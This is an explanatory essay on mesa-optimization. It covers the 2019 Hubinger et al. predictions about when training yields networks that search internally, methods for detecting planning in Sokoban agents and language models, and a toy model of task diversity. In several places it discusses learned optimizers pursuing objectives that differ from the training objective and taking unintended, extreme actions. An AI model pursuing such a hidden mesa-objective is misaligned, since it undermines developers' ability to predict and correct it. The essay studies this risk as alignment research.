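# When neural networks learn to search: the 2019 predictions about mesa-optimizers and the training evidence since

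## What the 2019 paper predicted

Mesa-optimization occurs when training a machine-learning model produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches over options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training would produce such a model and what its objective would then be. The first question had no experimental answer in 2019, so they used theory to list features of tasks and training methods that should make a mesa-optimizer more or less likely. Researchers have since looked for signs of planning inside game-playing agents, chess networks and language models, which makes it possible to check parts of the list.

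### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit acts on the units in the next layer, and together they determine what the network computes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities and risks, distinguishes deep learning from ordinary software engineering because the model learns its task from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, sets the weights instead of a programmer. In gradient descent, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

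Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards instead of correct answers. The network acts in an environment, such as a game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, and a policy network is a network, or part of one, that outputs a probability for each possible action.

A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity forward from one time step to the next, which gives it a working memory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the parts of its input that matter most for each output.

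### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function (a rule for scoring options) that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches possible weights for ones that lower the error, as does a planning algorithm that searches possible plans for a good one.

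Under this definition, a system that reliably produces a result without searching is not an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Filan had used this example, credited to Abram Demski, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* in 2018 to argue against definitions based on effects, such as the idea that a system optimizes whatever would be much lower if the system did not exist. Filan pointed out that, by that test, a person's liver optimizes their bank balance, because nobody earns much without a working liver. The machine-learning counterpart of the bottle cap is an ordinary image classifier, which gradient descent has optimized to make few errors but which does not, in general, optimize anything itself.

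When training produces a network that searches, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, which selects the network's weights. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one level above.) Programmers choose the base objective, which is what training scores the network on. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search. Nobody chooses it directly; it is the criterion that was associated with good scores during training.

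The objective a network searches for can differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red, and the reward is for reaching a door. A network that searches for routes to doors and a network that searches for routes to red things will earn the same reward. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, only the first network will still do what the programmers wanted.

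Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that is itself running an optimization algorithm, not a smaller agent inside the network. As an example of what that algorithm might look like, they cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its computations. They suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without anyone building it in.

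The alternative to search is a network of heuristics, learned rules that map features of the present situation to an action without evaluating its consequences. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that searches would play no better. Hubinger and colleagues thought heuristics suited many models of their day better than search, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

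### Why the conditions mattered

If training can produce an optimizer that nobody intended, it might take extreme actions that its developers never had in mind to pursue its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that lead to mesa-optimization as "very poorly understood". Developers who knew these conditions could predict where mesa-optimization was likely and try to discourage it.

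*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "inner alignment" for the problem of making a mesa-objective match the base objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. A developer who could reliably avoid mesa-optimizers would not face the inner problem. An imperfect solution to the outer problem might then be enough, since a network that does no optimizing might never pursue a flawed objective far enough to cause harm.

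Developers could therefore adjust these conditions to influence whether mesa-optimizers arise, but two of them involve tradeoffs. A penalty on computation should make mesa-optimizers rarer, but it also favors those that pursue an easily computed proxy for the base objective over those that use a faithful model requiring more computation. Greater model capacity, meaning a wider range of algorithms the network can represent, makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, but it also means the mesa-optimizer can represent the base objective more accurately.

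### The eleven factors

Much of the paper's reasoning starts from the premise that performing well at a task takes some minimum amount of optimization. This can happen during training, when the base optimizer tunes heuristics, or at run time, when the network searches for a good action in the current case. Anything that makes run-time search more useful, more compact to encode or easier for training to find should therefore favor mesa-optimizers.

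Hubinger and colleagues discuss eleven factors, if we count separately the training biases they group under one heading. Four belong to the task and seven to the base optimizer, where they include the network's architecture.

| Part of the system | Factor | Predicted effect on mesa-optimization | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Environmental diversity | Favors it | Search finds an action for the instance at hand, while heuristics fixed in training have to cover every instance |
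| Task | Compression of complex policies | Favors it | A short search procedure can stand in for a long list of responses |
| Task | Task restriction | Works against it | Narrow training removes the variety that makes search worthwhile |
| Task | Human modeling | Favors it | People often act as optimizers, so machinery for predicting them could also serve to optimize |
| Base optimizer | Reachability | Favors it where high, works against it where low | Training moves by small improvements, so half-built versions of a search must already help |
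| Base optimizer | Model capacity | Favors it | A wider range of possible algorithms is more likely to include search |
| Base optimizer | Simplicity bias | Favors it | Search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy |
| Base optimizer | Time penalties | Work against it | Search costs computation at run time, and ready-made heuristics cost little |
| Base optimizer | Information funnel | Favors it | Selecting a short code that in turn builds the network, as DNA builds a brain, presses toward compact designs |
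| Base optimizer | Statefulness | Favors it | Stored intermediate results give a network longer to complete a search |
| Base optimizer | Hard-coded search | Works against it | A search that programmers supply leaves less to gain from learning one |

Some of the eleven predictions overlap. The one about task restriction restates the diversity prediction as advice to developers, who could build many narrow AI services, as Eric Drexler had proposed, instead of one general system. Statefulness matters largely through its effect on two other factors. A network that can save its intermediate results has more time to compute, so it can run a wider range of algorithms and faces a weaker implicit penalty on slow ones.

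Diversity makes search useful, while reachability and capacity make it possible. Hubinger and colleagues say that more capacity makes a mesa-optimizer more likely, assuming the base optimizer has an incentive to find one. By that reasoning, an enormous network trained only on tic-tac-toe should still learn a set of rules rather than search. A study that enlarges a network and finds no more planning therefore refutes the capacity prediction only if planning would have helped with the task.

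*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, uses "algorithmic range" where the paper uses "model capacity". Both terms refer to how wide a set of algorithms training can find. The forum version also counts a network's limited size as a third source of simplicity bias, beside explicit penalties on complexity and the implicit bias of the architecture, because getting the most performance out of a small network favors compressed policies. The paper makes the same point under model capacity. Size therefore has two opposing effects, since a large network has more room for a search algorithm and a small one is under more pressure to compress. Neither version weighs one effect against the other.

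The predictions are firmer at the extremes. A tabular model, which stores a separate answer for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer. A hypothetical training method that returned the shortest program able to solve a task might quite plausibly return one. Realistic training lies between these, and Hubinger and colleagues found it "less clear" how far it would select for search. Their most tentative prediction, which they called a speculative conjecture, was that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit able to solve a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They based it on the idea that selecting for short descriptions favors mesa-optimizers, while selecting for fast computation disfavors them.

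The information funnel has no counterpart in ordinary deep learning, where training sets each weight directly. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested that one might appear if an outer process learned to design network architectures for many different problems.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" focuses mainly on reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers could plausibly appear in other kinds of training too, and named generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another cannot tell from real data. The paper does not discuss large language models directly, but it remarks that a model of humans might be a very good starting point for predicting data that humans generated, which applies to a network trained on human text.

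### The limits the authors stated

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations rather than concrete examples. They expected mesa-optimization to occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that inducing it at the time would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. The closest existing work they knew of was meta-learning, which trains a network on many varied tasks so that it learns how to learn. Two research groups had claimed to produce networks that ran their own learning procedure internally. Hubinger and colleagues reported those claims without endorsing them, and in their conclusion they called their work "still only speculative".

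The predictions also lack magnitudes. Each says only that more of some factor, other things equal, makes mesa-optimization more or less likely. Hubinger and colleagues do give a small mathematical model for the effect of diversity, which they describe as a toy with many questionable assumptions, but it doesn't predict how many training levels are needed for search to appear. If researchers find planning inside an agent trained in a varied environment, they have shown that training can produce planning there, but not that the variety was responsible. To show that, they would need to train otherwise similar agents with more and less variety and compare what they find inside. The same holds for every other row of the table, and such comparative experiments are harder to run.

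"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly concerned with systems that consistently push the world in an unsafe direction, and it assumes that internal search gives a system enough structure to do this. In a footnote, it calls the assumption reasonable but adds that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If search is not necessary, a network without it could still pursue something coherent and harmful, and keeping search out would improve safety less than the argument suggests.

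In 2019, researchers had only limited means of reading the internal workings of a neural network and no general, precise definition of "optimizer", so Hubinger and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, on the AI-safety podcast AXRP in 2021, still called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". Filan, in a later review of the bottle-cap post, knew of no definition that would let someone determine whether a system was an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism.

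Performance alone cannot show whether a network is a mesa-optimizer, because the 2019 definition concerns the algorithm a network runs, not how well it performs. A chess network that wins its games may be comparing lines of play internally or using a very large stock of good heuristics, and an observer cannot tell which from its results alone.

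## How to tell whether a network searches internally

A network's results cannot show whether it searches, so researchers need other kinds of evidence. Some kinds are much stronger than others, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a researcher has to show | How a network that does not search could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresighted behavior | The network makes moves that pay off only later, such as a sacrifice in chess | Training tuned its heuristics on similar positions |
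| Gains from thinking time | The network does better when it can compute for longer before acting | It uses the time to improve a single answer |
| Decodable future actions | A simple model can predict the network's later actions from its present internal activity | Its later actions follow so regularly from the present that any record of the present predicts them |
| Causal plan representation | Editing the activity that predicts the later actions changes those actions to match | Heuristics build one plan and never weigh it against another |
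| Comparison of plans | The network generates several plans, evaluates them and acts on the best | It could not, since this is search |
| Explicit objective | The network represents the criterion by which it scores plans | It could represent a goal and act on it by a fixed formula |

The 2019 definition requires the last two rows together, and a network with a causal plan representation can fail on both.

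Inferring an objective from a network's behavior doesn't show that the network represents that objective internally. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system has a "behavioral objective", which is the objective it appears to pursue. For a bottle cap, this might be a rule that awards one point for behaving exactly as the bottle cap does and zero for anything else. The bottle cap scores perfectly, but the rule doesn't explain why it behaves that way. Finding the network's own scoring rule and changing it would provide convincing evidence of an explicit objective. For instance, if a network finds routes to red doors in a maze, changing its represented target from red to blue should make the same route-finding machinery lead to blue things.

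### Definitions of plan, search and planning

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Guez and colleagues, who introduced this type of recurrent network in 2019, had concluded that it planned. Their evidence was that it played well, generalized to new levels and solved more of them when given extra time to compute. They did not define planning precisely.

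Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions:

- **Prediction.** A simple model *m*, such as logistic regression, can read the network's internal state *z*ₜ at time *t* and predict the action *a*ₖ that the network will take in a later situation *s*ₖ. On average, *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) for times *k* later than *t*.
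- **Causality.** When a researcher modifies *z*ₜ so that *m* predicts different actions, the network takes those actions instead.

The model *m* has to be simple because a powerful one could itself compute a good plan from the network's representation of the board.

To search, a network must generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. The plans can be partial, and the evaluation can rely on heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network did not search, even though it had a plan representation that causally affected its behavior.

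In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also set two conditions for planning in language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that it will write later, and this representation must have two effects. In forward planning, it causes the model to write that word at some point beyond the next token. In backward planning, it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an". This counts as backward planning if the model's representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an".

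Forward planning can occur without the planned word influencing the words before it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would be easy to predict without knowing the capital, so "Austin" probably doesn't influence that prediction.

Together, the two conditions require a causal plan representation and also require the later step to shape the earlier ones. Neither requires the model to consider alternatives, so a language model can plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense without being a mesa-optimizer.

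### What the methods can show

A linear probe is a model that predicts a fact, such as the direction a box will move, from a weighted sum of a network's activations (the values its units take on a given input). Researchers fit the weights on one set of examples and test the probe on another. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. A fair test should also fit a probe to the raw input, since some of the later moves may be predictable from the board position alone.

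Hanna and Ameisen note that probes can decode information that a model never uses. In the Sokoban network, one probe predicted the player's future moves fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100, but edits based on it changed the player's actions as intended only 7% of the time. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

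To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers edit the activations and watch what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen level. If *h* is the list of activations, *p* is the list of the probe's weights and α is the chosen level, the edited activations are:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) × max(0, α − *h*·*p*)

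The term *h*·*p* is the probe's current reading. If it is already above α, the edit changes nothing. Otherwise, the edit moves the activations in the probe's direction just far enough for the reading to reach α. An α that is too small may have no effect, and one that is too large can make the agent act at random.

Ablation means removing a component, usually by setting its activity to zero, to see what gets worse. In language models, researchers often ablate "features", patterns of activity that a second network has learned to pick out, ideally one for each concept. A drop in performance shows that the model needed the component, but not what the component did. Hanna and Ameisen found that ablating randomly chosen features sometimes hurt performance too. Strengthening features gave clearer evidence, because strengthening those that represented the planned word helped models choose the right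 article, while strengthening random ones did not.

Even then, an "accountant" feature might promote "an" only because the two happen to have similar internal directions. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only their direct effect on the output remained. The benefit largely disappeared, which suggests the features worked through intermediate steps.

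Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect, run the network on both, and replace the activity at one location in the first run with the activity from the second. If the output changes to match the second input, that location carried the difference. When researchers copy all the activity at a location, they do not need to know how the network encodes a plan.

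Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used patching to look for rhyme planning in small open language models. Anthropic researchers had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the line. Jacopin took pairs of poems with different rhymes and copied all the activity at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, so activity at the line break had little or no influence on the rhyme. This test would not have detected a plan stored elsewhere. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, consistently changed the rhyme by editing activity at the last word before the line break.

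Positive results need controls as well. Jacopin also injected features for a new rhyme at one position after another. The effect nearly always peaked at the last token of the prompt, just before the model wrote the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effect there in 25 of 30 trials, because any intervention affects the output most at that point. The location of the peak is therefore not evidence that the model chooses its rhyme there. But in two of the three setups with this control, the rhyme features had effects at least a hundred times larger than the random ones, so the size of the effect was informative.

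The logit lens translates a language model's internal activity into words. The model's last step uses a matrix to turn its final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to activity from earlier in the computation. If a feature gives a high score to "rabbit" several words before the model writes it, the feature may be part of a plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use the logit lens as a first filter. They then suppress the candidate features and count them as planning only if suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output. They mark a case "can't say" if suppression turns the output into nonsense or the planned word was already in the prompt.

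Nainani and colleagues assume that a feature is about the words it scores highly, so the lens would miss a plan in any other format, such as a representation of the structure of the rest of the sentence. Jacopin similarly mentions that choosing features by the words they promote tends to find features for saying a word immediately, which may not be the ones that hold a plan to say it later.

These differences in method affect whether researchers conclude that a model plans. Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the last word from a couplet's second line and asking the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it. On this and related measures, they found planning in models with as few as one billion parameters (weights), while Nainani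 and colleagues found none in a two-billion-parameter model completing a couplet. Both results could be correct, because Nainani and colleagues counted a model as planning only if they could identify features whose suppression removed the planned word and changed the words before it.

### Three hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model only needs to add two each time.

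Some causal tests can fail on the same example. Suppose the network keeps the last number in memory, and a researcher changes it from 6 to 20. The network will then print 22, 24 and 26, as a probe of that memory would predict. The stored number predicts and controls the later outputs, although it is only a record of the present. The backward-planning condition excludes this case, because nothing about 26 caused the network to print 22. Causal tests are therefore most informative when the right action now depends on what has to happen later, as in Sokoban, where pushing the first box too soon can make a level impossible to finish.

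The opposite case is a table that lists the best move for every legal chess position. No computer could store it, but a program using it would play perfectly and appear to have extraordinary foresight. The program would choose each move by finding the row for the current position and reading the answer. Extra time would not improve its play, and editing a row would change only that move. Using the table would involve no search, even though compiling it might have taken centuries of searching. Real chess networks are far too small to store such a table, so they have to compress what they learn, whether into heuristics or into search.

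TreeQN is a difficult case for a different reason: its tree search was built in. It searches over a compressed representation of the game to estimate the value of each action, and Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer "by design". If its learned parts work as intended, TreeQN compares plans, but it is not evidence that training can produce search that nobody built in. Finding a similar algorithm in an ordinary reinforcement-learning network would be evidence of learned optimization.

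### The dispute over search

In *Selection vs Control*, a forum post responding to the work on mesa-optimizers, AI-safety researcher Abram Demski argued that the 2019 definition covered only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options and score each one before it settles on an answer. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. The missile follows a single path and corrects its course along the way, and each correction affects what it can do next.

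The 2019 definition includes selection and leaves out control. That rules out bottle caps, as intended, but also plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent representation of a target. It may even rule out a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by formula. Such a missile represents its objective and works out how to reach it, but never compares alternatives. Chess programs do both selection and control, since they play each game once but search through many possible moves to do it. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents at some point before they search, but did not propose control as the one correct criterion.

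Demski made a stronger case in a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The post defines a "mesa-searcher" as a trained system that runs an internal optimization algorithm, and a "mesa-controller" as any trained system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether or not it searches. Demski argues that the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective.

Demski also doubts that anyone can clearly separate search from other methods. Several methods fall between trying every option and looking up a stored answer: heuristic search; methods such as binary search, which use the structure of a problem to narrow the options quickly; calculus, which can find a maximum without trying any options; and decision trees. Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" would cover any highly competent policy. Demski agreed to exclude systems that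 are "totally myopic", but was not sure how to define that.

Another option in the same post is to drop the requirement of search but keep that of an explicit objective, on the grounds that a represented objective makes consistent misalignment likely. A system might learn one harmful behavior by accident, but it would have little reason to learn several that serve the same harmful end unless it represented that end somewhere.

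In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, also an AI-safety researcher, thought it unlikely that dividing an AI system into an objective function and a model of the world would describe future systems well. Yet Shah gave about a 70% chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through roughly current techniques, presumably using the term more loosely than the 2019 definition. If future systems do not divide up in this way, researchers could fail to find an objective inside a network that still pursued something competently.

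Hubinger defended the stricter definition on AXRP. Two networks can behave identically throughout training and very differently afterwards, so researchers who want to predict what training will produce have to ask which internal algorithms it favors. With a definition based on search, they can ask how simple a search algorithm is and how easily gradient descent could find it. Hubinger thought those questions were much harder to answer about a system defined only by its behavior.

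Demski has the better argument about safety, since harm is just as bad when the system causing it doesn't search. But the 2019 predictions are about search. A time penalty should discourage search because comparing options takes computation, and that reasoning does not apply to a thermostat-like rule that needs almost none. To check the predictions, researchers have to look for search itself. A representation of a plan that causally affects the network's behavior is partial evidence of it.

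### Why an existence proof does not test a condition

Finding search or a plan in one network shows that training can produce it, but not which conditions were responsible. The Sokoban network had 900,000 different levels to train on, a working memory and several rounds of computation before each move. According to the 2019 predictions, all three should favor search. Any of them, or something else, might explain the plan inside the network.

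Researchers can test a prediction by varying one factor, holding the others fixed and measuring internal planning each time. To test the effect of task diversity, they could train copies of one architecture on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 levels, for the same number of training steps. They would need to train several networks on each number of levels, because training is partly random. Stronger causal plan representations in the networks trained on more levels would support the prediction, and the support would be greater if those networks also compared more plans.

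Differences in the networks' competence could distort the comparison. A network trained on few levels may fail on new ones, and a failed attempt may contain no usable plan even if the network plans on levels it can solve. Researchers should therefore also compare the networks on levels that all of them solve.

The measuring tools can also distort the results. In Jacopin's experiments, the size of the steering effect varied by up to six orders of magnitude, depending on which auxiliary network supplied the features. In one setup, replacing a single injected feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. An apparent difference between two networks could therefore come entirely from the tools.

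Hanna and Ameisen came close to a controlled test of model capacity by applying the same methods to five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But they did not train the models themselves, so the models may have differed in training as well as size. Each model also needed its own auxiliary networks to identify its features.

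## Why varied environments were expected to favor search

A few fixed rules cover every position in tic-tac-toe, but most tasks involve too many situations for that. A delivery robot rarely meets the same street scene twice, and a chess player soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. Hubinger and colleagues expected training on varied tasks to favor networks that search, and supported this prediction with a small mathematical model.

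### The argument

In this argument, optimization power means how far a process narrows down a set of options. Suppose only one in 1,024 possible policies plays a game well enough. Finding a good one means halving the set of candidates ten times, and each halving counts as one bit. The first premise is that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, whatever supplies them.

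This unit is awkward for gradient descent, which adjusts weights rather than repeatedly halving the search space. One suggestion, from the online discussion of the forum version by Hubinger and colleagues, was to work backward from the result. If a fraction *q* of all possible weight settings would do at least as well as the trained network, then training supplied −log₂ *q* bits. If only one setting in a million would do as well, that is about 20 bits. Because there are infinitely many settings, this method needs a convention for measuring fractions of them, so the bits are better suited to reasoning about tradeoffs than to measuring a real training run.

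The second premise is that either training, by tuning heuristics, or the trained network, by searching as it runs, can supply those bits.

According to the third premise, search at run time helps more when the environment is varied. Training happens before anyone knows which instance the network will face, so the heuristics it produces have to work for all of them. A network that searches has to solve only the instance in front of it. For example, preparing directions for every possible maze would take impractically long, but finding a way through one maze is quick. The network can also search a maze unlike any it has met, whereas training can repair a bad heuristic only after it has failed.

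Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants evolved simple behavior that has to work across a very wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the conditions they meet, and humans do so even in places where their ancestors never lived. However, the comparison is weak evidence that variety leads to search. Ivan Vendrov's forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) points out that evolution had an information funnel, the small genome, that gradient descent lacks and that may itself have favored search.

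### The toy model

The model describes an environment made up of *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. It has four other symbols:

- *P* is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization power that the trained network applies to each instance as it runs.
- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of *x* bits of search.
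- *x*\* is the value of *x* that gives the best result.

Once training has paid for the search procedure, it has *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning heuristics, and it must divide them among the *N* instances. The network's own *x* bits all go to whichever instance it is facing. The model assumes that training arrives at the value of *x* that makes the total for each instance as large as possible:

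*x*\* = arg maxₓ [ (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* ], where *f*(*x*) ≤ *P*

The condition on the right prevents training from using more than it has. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and *x* makes up nearly all of the total.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*, so the functions used here are only illustrations. Let *P* be 10,000 bits and let *f*(*x*) = 10*x*², so that each additional bit of search takes more training than the last. One more bit then takes about 20*x* bits of training, which could otherwise have provided 20*x*/*N* bits of tuning on every instance. Adding search is better as long as 20*x*/*N* is below 1, so the best amount is *x*\* = *N*/20, up to the point where search uses all *P* bits.

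| Instances (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*\*) | Training spent on search | Tuning left per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 1,000 instances, the ideal amount of search would be 50 bits, which would take 25,000 bits of optimization power. Training has only enough for about 31.6 bits of search, a limit the ideal amount reaches at roughly 632 instances. Variety makes the task harder, since the total per instance falls from about 1,000 bits at 10 instances to 31.6 at 1,000. But search adds only a quarter of a bit to the total at 10 instances, and it more than triples the total at 1,000.

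The pattern is very different if every bit of search uses the same amount *k* of the budget, so that *f*(*x*) = *kx*. The total is then *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *k*/*N*). Any search lowers this total when *N* is below *k*, so the best network does none. When *N* is above *k*, more search always raises the total, so training should put the whole budget into search. With *k* = 100 and the same budget, *x*\* is zero at 99 instances and 100 bits at 101. At exactly 100 instances, every division of the budget gives the same total.

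The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its shape. If researchers compared networks trained on 10 and 50 levels and found no search in either, the effect could be gradual but too small to detect, or it could appear suddenly at a larger number of levels. They would also need to keep the length of training fixed, because it changes how much search contributes. With the quadratic cost and 100 instances, multiplying *P* by ten leaves *x*\* at 5 but raises the tuning per instance from 97.5 bits to 997.5, so search contributes a much smaller share of the total.

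### Weak points in the assumptions

The model's most important simplification may be its assumption that every instance needs its own policy. One commenter on the forum version cited GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. When tasks have so much in common, adding more of them makes training more worthwhile, the opposite of what the model implies.

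I find this objection persuasive because the formula treats the two options unequally.

Search learned once in training helps on every instance, and some heuristics also apply widely, although the argument for search treats them as specific to one instance. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so "keep boxes out of corners that are not targets" is good advice on every level. The number of levels therefore matters less than how differently a player has to approach them. If 1,000 levels needed only ten distinct sets of heuristics, training would split its tuning 10 ways instead of 1,000, and *x*\* in the quadratic example would drop from 31.6 to 0.5.

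The model also assumes that the training effort needed to learn to search, *f*(*x*), does not depend on *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever a system applies it. In the discussion of the post by Hubinger and colleagues, Shah called this "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers were things like AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Practical search depends on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a set of linked points is hard in general but easy if the links are one-way and never form a loop. A network that searches efficiently has to learn such facts, and a more varied environment may have more of them to learn.

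Hubinger agreed that the cost would vary somewhat and changed the wording to "relatively independent". Hubinger still expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they needed, and less in how hard it was to learn to optimize. Shah had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement. It matters a great deal to the prediction because variety favors search in the model only if the cost of learning to search grows more slowly than variety does. For example, suppose the cost rises in proportion to the number of instances, so that *f*(*x*) = *Nx*². This cost equals the earlier quadratic cost at 10 instances, but *x*\* now stays at 0.5 up to 40,000 instances.

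Search may also fail on new instances. It works only if the network can identify the available actions, predict their results and evaluate those results. A chess program gets the rules from its programmers, so it always correctly predicts the position that follows a legal move. A network that has to learn how its environment works may learn it wrongly and search through consequences that would never happen.

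Running a search also takes computation, which the formula leaves out except for a footnote that puts a maximum on *x* because computing power is limited. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computation and memory inefficiently, and that this is a serious disadvantage in a network with a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for heuristics.

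### Could heuristics always be enough?

Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, assuming reasonable limits on computation. A commenter on their post disagreed, expecting that a large enough network with enough training could play well using a very large collection of heuristics. The commenter suspected that if a network did search, a larger one trained the same way would not. Hubinger replied that it was a matter of degree, since heuristics alone can do fairly well in a varied environment but adding search does better.

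Heuristics seem to be useless in some games. Cohen's *purely tactical games* describes one in which two players take turns adding a 0 or a 1 to a string. After each has made 64 moves, a computer calculates the string's secure hash, which determines the winner. Changing even one digit changes the hash unpredictably, so a half-finished string contains no patterns that a heuristic could use to tell who is ahead. Near the end, though, a player can search. With ten moves left, the game can finish in only 1,024 ways, and a computer can check them all.

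When someone raised a similar game in the 2019 discussion, the defender of heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, without yet knowing how to define them. The example also supports the case for learned search less than it appears to, because a network would have to learn to calculate the hash before it could search the game, and an almost correct hash is useless. Gradient descent would have no small improvements to follow, so it would probably find neither good heuristics nor search.

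### Many instances and many kinds of task

"Variety" can mean many instances of one task, such as a million generated maze layouts, or many kinds of task, such as mazes, chess and translation. *N* could count either. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition is vague on this point, because an environment can be varied in its details and uniform in its broad features, or the reverse. They suggest asking what happens when variety changes at one level and stays constant at the others.

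A single board game can be highly varied in the first sense. In chess, each side has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each, and the number of positions soon exceeds what a network could memorize. Yet the rules never change, and one general strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in every position. This is a favorable case for learned search because the network needs to learn only one set of rules to predict the consequences of moves.

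Training on many kinds of task has a less certain effect. Each new kind may have its own rules, which makes search harder to learn, but different kinds may also share useful features, which makes heuristics easier to learn. Shah nevertheless expected this variety to lead to mesa-optimizers. In the forecast that AI Impacts recorded, developers train an AI system on a huge variety of tasks, and gradient descent is too simple and inefficient to do sophisticated learning by itself, so it has to produce an optimizer that can. Shah had made a similar argument in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI-safety research, comparing such a system to humans, as optimizers that evolution produced. The argument depends more on the limits of gradient descent than on the number of tasks, and it concerns artificial general intelligence, so results from small networks can test it only indirectly.

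Experiments have varied the number of levels in a game or the number of regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from examples. These experiments mostly test the first kind of variety, because the rules of the game and the form of the problem stay the same.

### The advice to restrict tasks

If variety favors mesa-optimizers, building many narrow AI services instead of one general system might avoid them. Hubinger and colleagues thought this approach might remain competitive.

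Dividing the work in this way reduces the number of kinds of task each system sees, but each kind may still have many instances. Suppose that in the quadratic example every system has its own budget of 10,000 bits. A general system that handles 100 kinds of task with 10 instances each faces 1,000 instances and does best with 31.6 bits of search. If it is split into 100 narrow systems, each faces 10 instances and does best with 0.5 bits. But if each kind of task has 1,000 instances, the split doesn't change the best amount of search, because 1,000 instances are already enough for each narrow system to put its whole budget into search.

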